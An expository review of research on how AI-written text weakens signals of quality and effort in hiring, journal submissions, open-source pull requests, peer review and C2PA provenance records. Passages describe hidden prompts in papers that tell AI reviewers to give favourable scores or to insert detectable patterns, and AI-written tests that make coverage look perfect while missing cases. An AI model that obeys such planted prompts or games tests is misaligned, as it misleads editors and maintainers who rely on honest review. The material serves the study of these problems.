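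A slightly larger boost for experts is not enough, because AI also helps individuals by amounts the evaluator can't predict. Let V be the variance of expertise, N the variance due to chance, and B the variance of the AI boost. C is the covariance between boost and expertise, which is positive when experts gain more. The share of the variation in expertise that an evaluator can infer from a pitch is then

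V / (V + N) without AI, and

(V + C)² / [V × (V + N + B + 2C)] with AI.

In the paper's illustration, V and N are 1 and B is 2. Without AI, a pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise. If AI helps experts and novices equally on average, so that C is zero, the share falls to a quarter. Screening improves only when C is above about 0.62, and the share reaches two-thirds when C is 1. In principle, AI could also help evaluators by boosting novices so much that polish became a sign of inexperience, but Cowgill and colleagues think this is less likely.

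They tested the model in 2023 with 343 job candidates and entrepreneurs from Prolific, an online panel of research participants. Each wrote pitches for a field they had worked in and for one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to have real experience in the field. Unlike the employers on Freelancer.com, these evaluators knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT.

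ChatGPT raised the reading level of the pitches from roughly that of a final-year high school student to that of a final-year college student. Evaluators rated the pitches slightly higher but didn't conclude that more of the writers were experts. They found it harder to tell which writers were experts, and Cowgill and colleagues estimated that screening errors increased by 4% to 9%.

That range makes the effect sound clearer than it is. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The larger figures come from logarithms and from a measure of how unsure evaluators were. Evaluators mostly became less sure with ChatGPT, as confident correct judgements fell from 22% to 19% of the total and confident wrong ones fell from 17% to 16%. They were also poor judges with or without ChatGPT, since answering "50%" every time would have given a lower average squared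 error of 0.25.

ChatGPT helped novices more than experts among writers from English-speaking countries, and errors rose by about 19% on the logarithmic measure. It helped experts more among writers from other countries, and errors fell by about 16%. Someone with weak English who has spent years in the education business may know its English vocabulary well enough to direct ChatGPT, while a novice with equally weak English does not. The result for non-English-speaking countries supports the idea that AI can help people who understand a subject but struggle to write about it. However, evaluators became no more certain about writers from these countries, and their pitches improved less than other writers' pitches, contrary to the model's prediction.

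### Telling recruiters who used AI

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a letter to one of the companies, and about half were allowed to use ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

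ChatGPT raised the letters' quality by about 0.2 standard deviations, with larger gains for weaker applicants, but it didn't increase their chances of an interview. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT to improve the part about their motivation, and it mostly improved the introductions and conclusions instead. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. A signal can therefore lose some of its value without the people who use AI gaining anything. (They used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind current models, so the weakness in personal passages may not have lasted.)

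In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the letters. Some recruiters knew which letters had AI help, and others knew only that some letters did. On average, knowing made no difference to the grades. But recruiters who knew gave higher grades to the best letters written without AI, and were more likely to invite those applicants to the next stage. They seem to have valued evidence that an applicant could write so well unaided.

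This benefit would be hard to get outside an experiment. The researchers knew who had used ChatGPT because they controlled access to it and tracked the students' browsing. Recruiters who had to guess did no better than chance. Writing "I did not use AI" on an application takes no effort and the recruiter can't check it, so every applicant has a reason to write it.

### Complex prose in research papers

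Journal editors and reviewers also use good writing as a clue to quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before a journal has accepted them) for statistical traces of AI. After researchers first appeared to use AI, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the repository.

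Kusumegi and colleagues then compared the complexity of the writing, measured by word and sentence length, with whether the paper had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers without signs of AI were more likely to have been published if their writing was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were slightly less likely. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Complexity is an odd measure of good writing, since the Dutch study counted longer words as a fault, but it used to be associated with better papers.

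People choose whether to use AI, and those with weaker results may rely on it more, so the reversal doesn't show that using AI makes research worse. The detector also misses AI text that authors have heavily edited, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who carefully reworked every sentence would probably be in the group without signs of AI. Some of the difference may therefore reflect whether authors revised their drafts.

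### A journal with 42% more submissions

Editors at *Organization Science*, a management journal, could also see the papers that were never published. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reported that submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release while writing quality had declined, and attributed nearly all of both changes to AI-generated writing. By February 2026, most submissions used AI to some degree, according to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026). The analysis covered 6,957 submissions. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* reports that manuscripts with very little AI text were the most likely to be published in any journal.

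Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published* quotes the editorial's figures on decisions. When the detector classed more than 30% of a manuscript as AI-written, editors were nearly 30 percentage points more likely to reject it without sending it to reviewers. They invited authors to revise and resubmit 3.2% of manuscripts with at least 70% AI text, and over three times that share of manuscripts with little AI text. Manuscripts with 15% to 30% AI text did slightly better than average, so moderate use didn't seem to hurt.

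The editors probably made these decisions without recognising the text as AI-written. A competent reader may therefore still be able to find weak research behind fluent prose. But the writing had also got worse, so the editors may have been reacting to that instead. Either way, someone had to spend time on 42% more manuscripts.

The journal and freelancing data can show that features once associated with care now predict it less well, but not whether anyone reviewed a piece of work before its author sent it. A detector can at most estimate whether a person or a model wrote the text.

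### What evaluators used instead

When writing became less informative, employers relied more on applicants' past work. There is less evidence for other alternatives. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest.

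| Alternative | Finding or proposal | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | One standard deviation of reputation was worth $27.96 before ChatGPT and $46.24 in 2024 (Galdin and Silbert); its correlation with callbacks rose 22% (Cui and colleagues) | Employers' choices |
| Price | Employers' sensitivity to price hardly changed (Galdin and Silbert) | Employers' choices |
| Background check or market research | Evaluators would pay $2.10 to $2.40 more per pitch when the writer had ChatGPT (Cowgill and colleagues) | Stated willingness to pay |
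| Interview | The most common preference in hiring (Cowgill and colleagues) | Survey |
| Live test or short trial contract | Recommended for some jobs (Tuck School of Business) | Advice |
| Author's reputation or institution | Editors may rely on it more (Kusumegi and colleagues) | Prediction |

Some of the shift towards reputation may be a side effect of the extra applications. Freelancer.com lists applicants mainly by reputation, so an employer who has twice as many applicants and starts at the top of the list will see more established ones. Galdin and Silbert tried to allow for this by estimating which applications each employer had considered, and reputation still became more important among those.

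Reputation is also an imperfect replacement. Freelancers with better reputations were still more likely to finish a job with five stars, so employers had good reason to consider it. But reputation doesn't show how carefully someone has read a particular job post, and relying on it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Freelancers with no previous hires on the platform sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

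The lowest bidder won 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, so employers did not simply start choosing the cheapest applicant, the way they tend to in the simulation. Some drop would be expected anyway, because each applicant wins less often when there are twice as many.

Live tests take up the evaluator's time, which may be worthwhile when filling a permanent post. An employer who has 63 applicants for a $100 job and seriously considers about 17 of them is unlikely to interview many.

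## Surveys and records of code review and peer review

Software projects and academic conferences depend on routine review, and much of it leaves a public record. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which is a set of edits with a description. Maintainers examine it before they merge it or turn it down. Researchers send papers to conferences, where other researchers referee them. AI now writes some of the code, papers and reviews.

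### What code reviewers say they trust

Maintainers can no longer assume that the person who sent a pull request understands it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they handle pull requests that seem to be largely AI-written. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 of them. Respondents rated ten signs that such a pull request from a newcomer was credible, including these six.

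| Sign | Respondents who rated it highly or extremely influential |
|---|---|
| Professional response to initial feedback | 82.4% |
| Testing evidence beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Appropriate scope | 77.8% |
| Response to failed automated tests or bot comments | 71.5% |
| Active profile on GitHub, a site that hosts code | 23.4% |
| Stated intention to keep contributing | 21.3% |

Respondents gave most weight to how the contributor behaves during the review. Employers on Freelancer.com instead relied more on reputation when tailored proposals became less informative. But this question was about newcomers, who have little reputation to show. A GitHub profile is also easier to inflate than a rating from paying clients, and *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints about people sending AI-written changes to fill out their CVs.

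Written descriptions have lost much of their value. The most common reason Rahman and colleagues' respondents chose for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic description that seemed AI-generated (64.9%). Passing the project's automated tests wasn't enough either. If a rewrite meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged passed the tests, 52% said they would probably accept a human's version without further explanation, but only 20% said so of an AI's. One respondent used to glance over new tests and now checks them closely, because AI can write tests that make coverage look perfect but miss important cases.

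Few respondents wanted to exclude newcomers. If they suspected that a contributor had simply passed on AI output, 55.6% would ask for a demonstration of understanding before reviewing the code. Only 12.6% would close a request because it looked like unmodified AI output.

These are stated preferences, and a busy maintainer may be less patient than a survey respondent. The respondents were volunteers, so people with strong feelings about AI code may have been more likely to take part. Respondents also always answered the question about human code before the one about AI code, and only the AI version mentioned human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the difference in acceptance as an upper bound on the effect of authorship. Most importantly, the survey measured which signs reviewers value but not which ones predict good code, whereas the Freelancer.com data could be used to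 link tailored proposals to five-star results.

### What happens to AI-written code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and only other agents had reviewed a further 22.7%. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

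In projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Much open-source code never had a visible human review. The kind of participation differed more. Among requests that were reviewed, people did the reviewing without any agents for 25% of those written by humans, but only 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on human work.

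These records can't show how much review took place. A maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without comment leaves the same trace as one who never looked. A comment of "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review in this data. Duma and colleagues tried to separate such remarks from substantive criticism, but merged the two categories because their annotators disagreed so often. An outsider skimming the same page is unlikely to distinguish them more reliably.

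*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 68% of agent-written pull requests reviewed only by people, compared with 45% of those reviewed only by agents. Human reviewers may have improved the code, or they may have chosen to review changes that already looked promising. Merging is also a maintainer's decision, so it doesn't show that the code was correct.

To study the pressure on maintainers over time, Afroz and colleagues collected 1.2 million pull requests from 294 widely used projects. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and projected it into 2025 to estimate what would have happened without a surge in AI use. Projects received about 520 (7%) more pull requests a week than the model predicted. The share of pull requests that projects merged was 18% (about nine percentage points) below the prediction for one-time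 contributors and 3% below it for other contributors.

The data doesn't show who used AI, so other changes in 2025 could account for some of this. The merge rate could also have fallen because submissions got worse or maintainers became less willing to work with strangers. The same model estimates that people who contributed more than once sent nearly 500 of the 520 extra requests. That group includes anyone who sent two changes, even bad ones, so its members aren't necessarily trusted regulars. Still, rules aimed at first-time contributors would miss much of the increase.

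### Making a person responsible

Many projects have responded with written rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular GitHub projects. About 83% allow or encourage AI-written code and 15% forbid it. Two-thirds require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing the code, testing it and being able to explain it. An earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), found that 78% allowed AI, so projects do not seem to be moving towards bans.

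About 43% of the 281 policies explicitly make the human contributor responsible for the submission. The Linux kernel project requires a human sign-off on AI-assisted contributions and a tag disclosing the assistance, according to Afroz and colleagues. Such sign-offs come from the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about where code came from and the contributor's right to submit it. A sign-off therefore gives maintainers a person to hold responsible. It is weaker evidence that this person tested or understood the code, because anyone can add the line in a second.

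Contributors can take responsibility for code without disclosing that they used AI. The rules of Requests, a Python library, tell contributors to remove any tag that credits an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of every line, so a maintainer knows who is responsible for the code but not how they made it. Nearly half of the policies require contributors to disclose AI use, but that disclosure doesn't tell maintainers whether anyone checked the code.

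The penalties for breaking these rules matter more than the wording, since contributors have reason to be honest only if the expected penalty is at least as great as the effort of a review (the earlier condition pF ≥ r). The most common countermeasures that Hora and colleagues found were closing low-quality requests with little or no review, and banning or blocking users. Neither is much of a penalty for a stranger who has put nothing into the project. The Ghostty terminal project tries to raise the penalty with a public list of people who submit bad AI contributions, which other projects can also use. The list should deter people who care about their reputation, but it should have much less effect on people who can open a new account.

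Projects can also reduce the reward for false submissions. In January 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended a six-year programme that paid for reports of security flaws. Afroz and colleagues cite accounts that the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. People could fabricate a report with almost no effort and might earn a reward, while curl's volunteers had to investigate each one. The kernel's maintainers kept accepting reports but moved duplicate AI-generated ones off their private security list.

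Projects can also have known contributors vouch for new ones. Vouching could work as a signal if the person who vouches loses standing when the newcomer sends junk, but it would be evidence about the newcomer's character rather than about any particular change. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 practitioners and found that 39% said they were likely to adopt verified identity or endorsement by trusted members, while 67% said they were likely to check that contributors understood what they had submitted. Maintainers may see vouching as too much work, since it was among the strategies that required the most effort.

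### The cost to newcomers

The main objection to all these barriers is that projects recruit their future maintainers from people who start as strangers. An older study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that casual contributors were about 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the changes. A project that turns them away loses almost no code at first, but it may run short of maintainers several years later. Afroz and colleagues worry that it will look healthy in the meantime.

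AI has already made newcomers harder to help. One mentor told a mailing list that a patch used to show what had confused its author, but a model now hides that confusion. Another had enjoyed reviewing flawed first attempts because the mistakes showed a genuine effort to learn. This is a loss even when the AI-assisted code is better, because visible mistakes helped mentors decide what to teach and were decent evidence that a beginner had done the work.

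Almost 28% of the policies forbid AI in comments and discussions, twice the share that permit it. Maintainers understandably want to talk to a person, but these rules penalise programmers who write poor English. Directus, a data management tool, more sensibly lets contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write.

Maintainers can fairly reply that staying open to newcomers is of little use if nobody has time to respond to them. Some groups under the Python project took a year off from a mentoring programme because of burnout. Maintainers can also reply that good barriers need not depend on reputation, since a newcomer can keep a change small, test it and answer questions on the first day. Rahman and colleagues suggest that maintainers who close a request should explain what evidence would lead them to reopen it. The project behind Vitest, a testing tool, labels requests that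 seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.

These replies are convincing for rules about conduct, which a serious beginner can satisfy, but less so for rules that require an invitation or an existing relationship. PocketBase, a database tool, temporarily let only existing collaborators open pull requests because of AI spam. This surely reduced the spam, but it also kept out every careful outsider.

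### AI-written peer reviews

Peer review has the added problem that reviewers use AI themselves. The AI-detection company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026).

Any such figure depends on how good the detector is. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on reviews whose origin was known. Some missed nearly all the AI-generated reviews when set to make very few false accusations. Some detectors also respond to wording, so they can give similar scores to a review that a model invented and one that a person drafted and a model polished. Anyone who wants to know whether a human judged the paper needs to tell these apart.

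Duarte and colleagues built a detector, Sem-Detect, to do this. It breaks a review into separate claims and compares them with the claims in several AI-generated reviews of the same paper. Different models tend to raise similar points, while human reviewers raise more unusual ones. The detector combines this overlap with statistical features of the wording. They trained and tested it on about 3,000 human reviews from 2021 and 2022, 12,000 AI-polished versions of them, and 7,000 reviews that AI wrote from scratch.

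In tests against unpolished human reviews, Sem-Detect caught 76% of the AI reviews when set to wrongly flag only one human review in a thousand. The best earlier detector caught 61%, and a well-known general-purpose one caught 2%. When Duarte and colleagues added the polished human reviews, Sem-Detect misclassified fewer than 3.5% of them as AI-generated. At a conference with 60,000 human reviews, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 60 false accusations, and a rate of 1% about 600. These error rates come from a controlled test with older human reviews, and reviewers who have since read a lot of AI text may write more like it.

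Other reported error rates are less informative than they look. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) describes a detector that made no errors on 320 ICLR reviews, half of them AI-generated, but it had been trained on those same reviews. It then classified a growing share of ICLR reviews from 2022 to 2025 as AI-generated. In a study listed in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), commercial detectors classified 82.8% of AI-written biomedical reviews as human. The increase in AI-written reviews is believable because several methods find it, but its size is much less certain. A detector score alone seems too weak a basis for punishing a reviewer.

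In 2025 ICML, another leading machine learning conference, banned reviewers from using language models at all. In 2026 it allowed them to use AI to edit their reviews for clarity. The new rule makes a distinction close to the one Sem-Detect tries to draw. It is fairer to reviewers who write in a second language, but harder to enforce, because organisers now have to work out where the judgement in a review came from.

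Duarte and colleagues describe a method in which organisers hide an instruction in the PDF that tells any language model to include a detectable pattern in its review. It resembles a seeded error, except that it tests whether the reviewer gave the file to a model. Authors have also used hidden prompts for their own benefit, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites papers at ICML 2025 that asked AI reviewers for favourable scores this way. Such a prompt would have no effect on a referee who read the paper personally.

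None of these methods detects whether a referee read the paper carefully, which is what matters to authors. A referee who skimmed the abstract and typed three vague paragraphs by hand would pass any detector, while one who spent a day on the paper and had a model write up dictated notes could be flagged.

### Referees who read only the text

Some referees are now AI agents, so researchers can ask how reliable their approval is. In *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 AI agents do research for twelve weeks, and the agents produced 936 studies and set up their own journal. Bichler and Gopal report that referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

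These referees were evidently AI agents too. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the agents as reviewing each other, while the human operators provided the hardware, budgets and research topics. The result therefore doesn't show how well human referees would have done.

The referees' flags barely distinguished flawed drafts from corrected ones. The referees flagged 11 flawed drafts and 10 corrected versions, so if half of all drafts were flawed, a flag would raise the chance that a particular draft was flawed from 50% to 52%. The gap between 11 and 10 could easily be chance, though with so few drafts a real difference could also have gone unnoticed. An editor who looked only at the flawed drafts would have thought the referees were fairly good, since they caught more than two-thirds of them, but they also flagged most of the corrected versions.

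Another benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), seems to contradict this because it measures false positives as a share of complaints, not of papers. It tested nine AI systems on papers without planted errors, and a panel judged which of their complaints were clearly false. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. On 15 machine learning papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints, and the panel judged 12 of them clearly false. A system can therefore have a low false-positive rate and still complain about every paper it reads. An editor needs to know whether a complaint is serious enough to matter, as well as whether it is true.

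Access to the underlying work may matter more than the choice of referee. According to Maier, the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so a checker could rerun them. The agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Human referees often see only the text, so they can't run such checks.

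### Questioning someone who has an AI

If neither the work nor a written review shows that someone understood the work, the obvious alternative is to ask them about it. Many code reviewers favour this, but no experiment seems to have tested whether it still works when the person can consult a model. The evidence is indirect, and discouraging for written questions.

Reviewers mostly question contributors in comments on a pull request, where contributors can take hours to reply. They can paste the question into the model that wrote the code and post its answer. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. That seems right, but the understanding could come from the model rather than the contributor. Plate, a text-editing framework, already welcomes AI-written pull requests and tells agents to resolve or reply to bots' review comments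 after dealing with them. An agent could therefore also write the professional responses that reviewers valued most in the survey.

Afroz and colleagues are more hopeful about questions tied to the contributor's own situation. Maintainers could ask why the change is needed, which alternatives failed, and what the contributor thinks of each round of comments. A genuine user who ran into a bug can answer these easily. Someone sending changes to fifty projects would have to keep track of different answers for each one, although a model could help with that too. Afroz and colleagues leave open how quickly AI agents will learn to pass such checks, and they warn that if maintainers use AI to judge the answers, contributors may be able to fake engagement as easily as code.

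On a live call, a contributor no longer has hours to answer but may still read a model's answers off a screen. In the earlier hypothetical case, three correct answers were strong evidence that someone had read a report, until people who hadn't read it had a model that was usually right. Questioning would be better evidence if the contributor shared their screen and changed the code without an assistant while the maintainer watched. This resembles the supervised trial in the formal models and has the same drawback of taking up an expert's time.

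Some projects might have time for live conversations with contributors. Based on Afroz and colleagues' figures, one-time contributors sent about 450 pull requests a week across the 294 projects in 2025, or one or two per project. At ten minutes each, an average project would spend about a quarter of an hour a week, plus the time needed to schedule conversations across time zones. The most popular projects would need far more time. Shy beginners might also not turn up. None of the ten countermeasures that Hora and colleagues identified involves a live conversation.

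A useful experiment would ask people to defend changes that they had or hadn't reviewed, with and without a model, and measure how often questioners could tell who had reviewed them. It should also include people who studied the change only after sending it. They might answer every question correctly, and a maintainer who mainly wants someone to fix the code later may not care when they learned it. But an author whose paper a referee rejected would care whether the referee read it before writing the review.

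## Inspections of provenance standards such as C2PA

A finished report or referee's review doesn't show whether or when its author read the material. Software that records each step as people work could provide some evidence of this. A prominent standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, including Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

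C2PA calls its signed records Content Credentials. They are best known for photographs, videos and AI-generated images, but PDFs can also carry them, as can plain text documents since version 2.3 of the standard. The consultancy in the opening example could therefore attach one to its forty-page report.

### How a Content Credential works

Suppose someone makes an image with a program that supports the standard. The program builds the credential in four steps:

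1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One of them has to list actions, such as creating or editing the image.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data it covers. The hash goes into another assertion and ties the record to this particular file.
3. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate accompanies the signature and identifies the signer.

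The finished record usually sits inside the file, though a publisher can also keep it somewhere else.

A reader can check the record with a program called a validator, which recalculates the hash and tests the signature. The validator also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a trust list. C2PA keeps its own list, which is open to any certificate authority that meets its requirements. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website. In both cases, the certificate helps establish identity but doesn't show whether the content is reliable.

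If someone edits the image later, the editing program adds a new record that refers to the earlier version. A file can therefore carry a history that covers several people and programs. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that this history may have gaps, because people can edit a file with software that doesn't update the record.

### An AI image with human edits

C2PA's July 2026 white paper, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, gives an example of an AI-generated image that a person later edited. A fictional program called Fabrikam Studio opens the image at 10:00 on 1 April 2026 and, ninety seconds later, records an edit with the source "humanEdits". If the signature and hash are valid, a reader learns that the program recorded the edit as human.

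| What a reader might want to know | What the record provides |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the image or its record since the program signed them? | A test of the hash and signature |
| Who signed the record? | A certificate, usually that of the software's maker |
| What did the signer state? | The program opened an existing image, and a human edited it 90 seconds later |
| Did a human really make the edit? | Only the signer's statement |
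| Did anyone examine what the image shows? | Nothing |
| Is the image accurate? | Nothing |

The example doesn't name the person or describe the edit. C2PA recommends but doesn't require that programs mark the part of an image that someone changed. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for software developers, defines "humanEdits" as augmentation, correction or enhancement by one or more people using non-generative tools. Brightening the sky would presumably count.

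Edits are also poor evidence of review. Cropping an AI-made chart without reading it creates an edit to record, but spending an hour comparing the chart with its source data creates none if the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

### Why the standard doesn't judge truth

C2PA acknowledges these limits, saying that validation shows whether the information is well formed, untampered with and signed by someone on a trust list, not whether it is "true". This is reasonable for a technical standard, because no validator could check the caption of every photograph, and a record of origin is useful without that check. For example, a reader who already trusts a newspaper can confirm that a picture came from it and that nobody has altered the picture since.

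Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) that validated provenance doesn't prove content is true, and that trust in the content depends on how far someone trusts the signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge that C2PA doesn't stop legitimate signers from making misleading assertions.

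The defence is less convincing when companies advertise the records as proof of authenticity. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates sometimes overstated what the technology delivers. A reader who sees a reassuring symbol beside a report can hardly be expected to know that it covers the file's history and doesn't verify the footnotes.

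### A field for human oversight

C2PA also has an assertion called "c2pa.ai-disclosure", which describes how AI contributed to a file. Its only mandatory field is the type of model. One optional field is "humanOversightLevel", which the July white paper describes as a signal of how far humans were involved in generating the content. Google (2026) has published code for the assertion that is meant to match version 2.4 of the specification. The code lists "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated" as the values for this field.

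A Content Credential can therefore include a claim that a human validated the content. But neither the white paper nor Google's code specifies what someone has to do before making that claim. Like the consultancy's "reviewed by our team", it could cover anything from a glance at a thumbnail to a day of checking every figure against its source.

The timing of the record matters too. In the white paper's example, the disclosure accompanies the action that creates the image. An image generator that signs its output immediately cannot record whether anyone checks it later. A second program would have to add a new record after the review, and someone would have to enter the fact that the review had taken place.

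Whether the signer vouches for a field in a C2PA record depends on whether it belongs to a created or a gathered assertion. Created assertions come from the program that makes the claim, and the signer takes responsibility for them. For example, an editing program might record that it cropped an image. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere, such as a camera model copied from a photo's existing metadata, and the program includes them in the signed record without the signer vouching for them. The Content Authenticity Initiative cites information entered by a person as an example of a gathered assertion.

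Neither gathered nor created assertions work well for "human_validated". If a reviewer ticks a box and the software follows this guidance, the disclosure is gathered, and the signer doesn't vouch for the answer. A software maker could instead mark the disclosure as created and vouch for it, but its program has detected only a click. The white paper doesn't specify which kind to use, and the Initiative's software treats every assertion except the hash as gathered by default. The signature protects a gathered assertion from later changes, so a reader can tell it was there when the program signed the record, but not who checked the content or how.

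### Adding a named person

An identity assertion can supply the missing name. It lets a person or organisation sign selected assertions with their own credential, separately from the software maker's signature. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft specification, gives the example of a photojournalist, Alice, and her photo editor, Bob. The record links Alice to the pictures she took and the edits she made, and links Bob to his later changes. One identity assertion can also cover another, so a newspaper could endorse Bob's credential.

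According to the draft, such a signature generally indicates that a person authorised the work or actively took part in producing it. Bob can authorise a picture without looking at it closely. However, the standard lets organisations write custom assertions. A consultancy could define one for the precise statement about the eighty footnotes suggested earlier, and the reviewer could sign it with an identity assertion.

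This would be an accountable attestation, much more useful to the purchasing manager than "human_validated". The software would make the statement difficult to alter or disown, but the reason to believe it would still be the penalty for lying, as with a signature on paper.

Named signatures also reduce privacy. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes people losing control over their personal information. In another of the working group's examples, a human rights organisation removes the identity of a woman who filmed violence at a protest before publishing her footage. This protects her, but viewers must rely on the organisation's word about who filmed it.

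### The camera that signed a flying pug

Photography should be one of the easier uses for signed records, because a camera detects the light that reaches its own sensor. In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found that a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure feature let him get a valid signature for a picture the camera hadn't taken.

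He first did this with a photo from a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that he later got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Nikon told users that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer proof of provenance, which also affected photographers who had not exploited the flaw.

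The suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. Validators also didn't check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed it, as they should have.

Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. In their security analysis, validators still gave conflicting results for the Nikon signature. An Adobe tool reported it as valid and another tool as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, since looking up a certificate online can reveal which one someone is interested in. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could protect privacy better by downloading lists of revoked certificates, but the specification forbids this.

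C2PA recommends that programs store proof of a certificate's status when they sign. That would not have exposed the pug image, because the camera signed it before Nikon revoked the certificate. Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Golaszewski and colleagues also found weaknesses beyond this camera. Someone could replace the time on a record without detection, which matters to a reader who wants to know whether a review took place before publication. They also changed the location stored in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. One image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

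C2PA runs a conformance programme for products that use the standard. Makers have to sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they comply. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on what makers report about their own products and doesn't examine the source code. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

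Camera makers can also add better sensors and checks. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can test whether a camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat picture on a screen, though as of December 2026 it covers only still images. A claim of human review is harder to support with such checks, because no ordinary device can measure whether someone has understood a page.

### What platforms do with the records

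Even a valid provenance record doesn't help readers who never see it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether four social media platforms labelled AI content in September 2026. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Free tools could detect machine-readable signs of AI in 15 of the files. The researchers uploaded the files from empty accounts and checked after 24 hours which ones the platforms had labelled as AI.

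The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. TikTok and YouTube both list C2PA records among the signals they use, but neither labelled the test uploads from OpenAI, whose output carried such records. The results were better than in an earlier test that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads and TikTok about a third. With so few files, one or two tools can change a platform's score considerably.

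When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original provenance signals were gone. Those that remained could be detected by OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached a record of its own AI label to the downloaded file. The test didn't cover claims of human review, but deleting a record would also delete any "human_validated" field in it.

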